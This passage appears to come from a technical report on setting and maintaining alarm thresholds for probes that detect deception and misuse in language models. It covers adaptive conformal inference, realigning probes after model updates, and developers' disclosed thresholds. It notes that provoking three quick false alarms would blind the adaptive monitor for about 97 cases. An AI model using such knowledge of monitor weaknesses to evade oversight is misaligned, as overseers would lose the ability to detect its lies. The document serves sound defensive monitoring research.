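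The worked example uses the earlier estimate that honest role-play has a 29% FPR at a threshold that gives 1% on other honest replies. When 5% of honest replies are role-play, a threshold of 2.80 keeps the overall FPR at 1%. When the share rises to 20%, the same threshold gives an FPR of 3.2%. Weighting raises the threshold to 3.43, which restores the 1% FPR without any new text but reduces recall from 58% to 33%. The higher threshold also rests on very little data, because only 50 of the 1,000 calibration cases are role-play and the highest two or three scores among them determine the threshold.

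The method guarantees the intended average FPR if the weights are exactly right and each kind of honest text still scores as it did before. A model update breaks the second condition, so the operator must first run the calibration set through the new model. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of text that the calibration set lacks. The exact weights are also seldom known, so they are usually estimated from the output of a classifier trained to tell old traffic from new, which makes the guarantee approximate. If the new traffic contains more lies, the classifier may give extra weight to the honest cases that most resemble lies, which raises the threshold when it should stay the same.

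Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumptions about traffic and correct the alarm as errors come in. Applied to false alarms, their rule changes the working target after each honest case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the honest case raised an alarm and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size that the operator chooses. Each false alarm lowers the working target sharply, which raises the threshold, and each quiet case raises the target a little. After T honest cases, the share that raised false alarms differs from α by at most

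(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chose. With a 1% target, a starting value of 1% and a γ of 0.005, the difference is at most 199/T, so about 40,000 honest cases guarantee a long-run rate within half a percentage point of the target.

The guarantee does not apply to any particular moment, and the alarm can behave badly in the meantime. At these settings, three false alarms in quick succession push the working target below zero. No score can then trigger an alarm until 97 more honest cases have gone by. An attacker who could provoke three false alarms would get a period without monitoring. A smaller step makes this less likely but slows the response to real drift.

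The rule also requires labels showing which cases were honest. Treating every conversation without an alarm as honest does little harm when lies are rare. A reviewer must judge each alarm, and until the verdicts arrive, the threshold reflects old traffic. An operator who fed back only the reviewed alarms would raise the threshold after each false alarm and never lower it. Wrong verdicts do more lasting damage. If a reviewer mistakes a skilful lie for an honest reply, the rule counts it as a false alarm and raises the threshold, making similar lies harder to catch, much as a contaminated calibration set does. Controlling recall in the same way would require timely labels for lies that raised no alarm, which operators almost never have.

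### Mapping the new activations back

When an update has turned the model's activations away from the probe's weights, the operator can fit a map that turns them back. This realignment needs the same text run through both versions of the model, but no labels. If the map multiplies the new activations x by a matrix A and adds a fixed list of numbers u, the frozen probe's score becomes

w·(Ax + u) + b = (Aᵀw)·x + (w·u + b)

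where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The operator computes the new weights Aᵀw once, as when moving a probe to another model.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training run. Duan fitted one map for each model, update and layer, using prompts separate from the test prompts. In 105 combinations, the probe had not lost enough accuracy to need repair. Realignment repaired the probe in all of the other 111 by Duan's criterion.

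| Monitor | Combinations repaired, out of 54 | AUROC before the update | AUROC after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 51 | 0.855 | 0.853 to 0.861 |
| Harmful prompts | 27 | 0.951 | 0.954 to 0.958 |
| High stakes | 24 | not reported | not reported |
| Refusal | 9 | not reported | not reported |

The personal-data monitor recovered nearly all of the 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC it had lost. Two controls made the probes much worse. One was a random rotation, and the other was a map fitted to shuffled pairs, with each prompt's new activations matched to another prompt's old ones. The gains therefore came from matching the two models' activations on the same text, not from the extra flexibility of a map.

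Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. Both conditions are lenient for an alarm. In the worked example, a probe whose AUROC fell from 0.983 to 0.921 would count as repaired at 0.952, where recall at a 1% FPR is 51%, compared with 75% before the update. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would catch about 6% of lies at that FPR, if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal spread. The two monitors with reported figures, which account for 78 of the 111 repairs, did far better than the criterion required. Those figures are for the best label-free result, so they may be slightly too high if Duan picked the best map by its test score.

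A more serious limit is that the test could not show whether the probes also needed new thresholds. Duan ordered the possible repairs from least to most effort: realignment, score calibration, training on a few labels, and full retraining. Duan assigned each stale probe the first repair that met the criterion, and none needed score calibration. But the criterion was based on AUROC, and score calibration normally means an increasing rescaling of the scores, which can't change AUROC, so it could not have helped a probe meet the criterion. Duan acknowledges that the test doesn't distinguish between the other three repairs, because no probe needed more than realignment.

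AUROC also misses some errors in the map. The map's constant term, u, adds w·u to every score, so a wrong value would leave AUROC unchanged but could still multiply the false alarms. A map can also shrink the scores, as ridge regression tends to do. If realignment made every score in the worked example 10% smaller, the AUROC would be fully restored, but at the old threshold the FPR would be 0.49% and recall 66%. Duan reports no FPR after repair. An operator who realigns a probe should assume that the old threshold no longer applies and set a new one using realigned scores.

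The text used to fit the map also affects how well a probe transfers. In Alpman and Altun's transfers between different models, fitting on 600 sentences of neutral prose gave mean-shift probes an AUROC of 0.78 on prompt injections from an unfamiliar data set. Fitting on 600 sentences that mixed prose, code, dialogue and other languages gave 0.89, which was better than the result from 5,000 sentences of the original prose. Unlabelled text from the task itself raised the average over their four main tasks by a further 0.02. For a deception probe, this suggests fitting the map on varied replies, including fiction and role-play, and on the tokens the probe reads. Duan's probes read the last token of a prompt, and a map fitted there may not suit the tokens of a reply.

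Realignment also requires the old model or its stored activations. Storing one layer's activations for 600 replies of 200 tokens each takes about a gigabyte if each activation has 4,096 entries, so it makes sense to save them before retiring a model. Without the old model or its activations, the operator has to retrain the probe. Duan recommends trying realignment first after any fine-tuning and retraining only the probes that stay stale. That order makes sense when labels are hard to get. But running the standard deception probe's training texts again takes very little compute, so its operator may as well do both and compare the two probes on known lies.

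### What developers disclose

AI companies have published some details of how they set thresholds for misuse monitors, and Anthropic's account is the fullest. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four systems that detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first three use fine-tuned language models as classifiers. The researchers set these classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the real user conversations in WildChat, then measured refusals on Anthropic's own traffic.

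| System | Target on WildChat | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.1% for the larger one alone | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | not stated | 0.050% |

Production traffic triggered fewer refusals than the calibration set, the opposite of what happened with the jailbreak detectors that researchers had calibrated on tidy instructions. Part of the fall in the third row is by design, since both classifiers had to flag an exchange, so the second row is a cleaner comparison. Some production refusals must also have been correct, so the true FPRs were even lower. A threshold that is too strict for its traffic loses recall unnecessarily. In the worked example, a threshold has an FPR of 0.1% on one kind of traffic and 0.038%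 on another. Lowering it by 0.28 for the second kind would raise recall from 46% to 57% within the original 0.1% FPR budget.

In the fourth system, a probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier based on a smaller Claude model. During a trial on live traffic in December 2025, it passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. The final score is a weighted sum:

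final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

This arrangement reduces the effect of some drift. If the probe's scores rise, the second classifier mainly has more to read, although an offset of 1 in the probe's score still adds 0.55 to the final score. A fall in the probe's scores is more dangerous because the second classifier never sees an exchange that the probe doesn't pass on. Cunningham and colleagues do not state how they chose either threshold or when they would revise them. They mention that an earlier version of the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, a difference that would not be visible in an overall rate of 0.05%.

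In Google DeepMind's Gemini experiments, Kramár and colleagues set probe thresholds using a weighted-error rule that first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. False alarms were rare, but the probes missed so many attacks that the researchers raised the weight to 5. For the rolling-window probe, false alarms on ordinary short prompts then rose from 0.2% to 0.7%, while missed short attacks fell from 16.7% to 8.6% and missed long ones from 10% to 3%. Their paper does not give the thresholds that Google uses on live Gemini traffic.

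According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains and tunes its activation classifiers for misuse separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. When a classifier fires, the system pauses the reply and runs a separate check for harmful content. Training new classifiers for each model avoids the problem of reusing an old probe, but traffic can still change after release. In the GPT-5.6 card, which introduced these classifiers, OpenAI describes its general approach as starting conservatively and improving with real-world use.

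OpenAI watches for unauthorised actions by the model itself, the closest of these risks to deception, with a monitor that reads Astra's written reasoning and its actions. The card calls the monitor's thresholds conservative but gives no figures. OpenAI's announcement *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, warns that the safeguards may sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. OpenAI plans to keep calibrating the safeguards to reduce these interruptions, but doesn't say what data it will use, how often it will recalibrate, or how it will check that fewer interruptions don't mean more missed violations.
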